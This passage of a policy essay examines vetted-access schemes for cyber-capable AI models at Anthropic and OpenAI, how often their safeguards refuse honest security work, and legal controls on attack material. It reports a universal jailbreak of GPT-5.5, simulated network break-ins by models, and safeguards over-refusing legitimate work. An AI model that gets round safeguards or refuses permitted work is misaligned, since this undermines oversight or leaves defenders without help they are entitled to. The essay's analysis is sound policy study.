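An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number. To get Red Team Access, it must also show that its testers are established. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation, for example, needs a registration at least a year old, two testers with certificates in offensive security, public information about its services, and a recent report or client reference.

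Anthropic lets open-source maintainers and bug hunters apply for Defense Access, and aims to decide within two days. A maintainer can use it to check whether a reported flaw is real, but individuals can't get the tier for developing exploits.

Students are worse off. A student who pays for a plan might qualify as an individual researcher, but there is no free route. Small firms applying for the Red Team tier are asked for certificates that a beginner would still be studying to earn. A university can apply as an organisation, but the tier is for teams whose core work is offensive, and a second-year class would hardly fit that description. Training companies may also be excluded, because Anthropic isn't yet accepting applications for products whose customers can prompt the model themselves, and a course built on Mythos would presumably be one.

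In an October version of the same page, Anthropic also listed an applicant's legal environment as a ground for refusal, along with the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. The company is more cautious about applicants who mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These worries about diversion are sensible, but the restrictions will exclude some honest defenders because of where they live.

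Another weakness of employer sponsorship is that the employer may misjudge the employee. *Policy Pulse* reported in April 2026 that two people who worked in the cyber-security industry had pleaded guilty to ransomware attacks that extorted about $1.2 million. Both would probably have passed an employment check. For similar reasons, Petersen and colleagues advise against a register of approved hackers. Criminals could sign up to win vendors' trust, and an honest person who found a flaw by chance would have to wait to be registered before reporting it.

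A company can withdraw a vetted user's access to a model, but the teacher of a closed class can't take back a lesson once a student has repeated it to a friend or posted the slides. Someone who steals an approved user's login can still use the model until the company notices. Anthropic therefore makes Defense Access customers replace their access keys every seven days, and will stop allowing such keys from 15 December 2026. It also keeps records of what approved users do, so it can withdraw access later.

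### One model with two names

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards for cyber-security and biology and is available to everyone. Organisations that work in those fields can apply for Mythos. The verification programme's rules also allow individuals to apply if they qualify for Defense Access.

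Anthropic had reached this arrangement quickly. At the start of June, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that about 200 groups had access to an earlier Mythos. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, which announced a wider release to selected defenders, said that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release. It called making them both strong and precise "a major challenge". On 9 June, Anthropic announced Fable 5 for general use.

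When the safeguards on Fable 5 detected a risky request about cyber-security, biology or chemistry, they could block it, pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8, and tell the user. A learner would then get a weaker answer, though it might still be good if the question was simple.

OpenAI began its own scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals. In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses legitimate security work less often and can analyse compiled software without the source code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported that OpenAI was extending access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May.

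In April, OpenAI and Anthropic looked quite different. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI as moving from limiting what a model could do towards checking who was using it. By autumn, Anthropic was admitting verified individuals too. For a learner, the main remaining difference may be that Anthropic reserves exploit development for organisations.

### How often the safeguards refuse honest work

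This is hard to answer from the published figures. Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards sent requests to the older model in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. But most people don't use a chatbot for security work. Suppose 20 sessions in 1,000 involve security, and the safeguards interrupt 15 of those and no others. The overall rate would be only 1.5%, but a security student would be interrupted in three sessions out of four.

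Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as before. If both claims are true, most of the requests that are no longer blocked were probably harmless, and the previous version had been refusing a good deal of legitimate work. The 55% figure doesn't show what share of legitimate security requests the new version refuses.

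Anthropic warns verified users that they may still get refusals for work their tier allows. According to TechRound, OpenAI has also acknowledged that its automated monitors can affect security professionals while the company adjusts them.

A better measurement would start with a few hundred tasks that working testers and security teachers have needed help with, each with written permission from the system's owner. Researchers could run them on Fable and on each tier of Mythos, and count refusals, weaker answers and warnings separately. Some tasks should be worded the way a beginner would ask, because a student may just ask how to break into something without mentioning the contract and the test environment, as a professional knows to do.

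### Is the delay worth the exclusions?

The case for restriction is stronger for models than for books or courses, because a reader of an attack manual still has to carry out the attack. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Policy Pulse* reports that Mythos finished it in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. A tool like this could turn Scott Culp's novices into competent attackers without teaching them anything. Identity checks also deter people who would misuse a model anonymously but not under their own name.

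Restriction mostly delays access, however, and perhaps not for long. The American testing body CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was about eight months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. Nobody checks the identity of its users, and they can retrain it to refuse less. If the gap held at eight months, a model as capable as Mythos 5.2 would be free to download by the middle of 2027. The delay is useful if defenders spend it fixing their software, though it does nothing for those who can't get access to the restricted models.

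Safeguards also fail before the time is up. The universal jailbreak that the British institute found for GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request its testers tried, including when the model acted as an agent over several turns. Skilled attackers may be able to get past the safeguards too, while a teacher who obeys the terms of use has to accept the refusal. Petersen and colleagues make the same complaint about section 202c, arguing that criminals use the forbidden tools anyway, so the ban mainly restricts the people who would have reported what they found.

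Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access has created a new centre of power, because AI companies now help choose which defenders get the best tools. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell those tools. Forrester adds that cost widens the gap between rich and poor defenders even where approval doesn't. An applicant whom Anthropic turns down can currently reapply to Anthropic after seven days, but an appeal to somebody outside the company would help.

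These measures also apply to different kinds of material. They fall roughly as follows on the five-level scale of detail, which runs from naming a class of attack to releasing a tool that automates it.

| Measure | Levels it could control | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's section 202c | Five, and four when the attack is a program | Explanations, and probably injections in ordinary language |
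| Britain's section 3A | Four and five; three if the text also works on real products | Anything supplied without criminal intent or a belief that crime is likely |
| China's 2021 rules | Two to four until a fix exists; five at any time | General warnings, and material published abroad |
| Export controls on intrusion software | Five, when a seller supplies it privately | Anything already public |
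| Closed or vetted courses | Three | Free labs, and whatever students repeat |
| Model safeguards and vetted access | New material at four and five that needs a model's help | Published attacks, downloadable models, and attacks a person can write alone |

None of these controls restricts level one much, and few people would want them to. Level three is hardly restricted either, since anyone with a browser can use GitHub's game and the other free labs. The controls focus on working attacks and automated tools, where the danger is greatest, but they suit conventional hacking better than attacks on agents, because a person can write a simple injection without Mythos, a certificate or a class.
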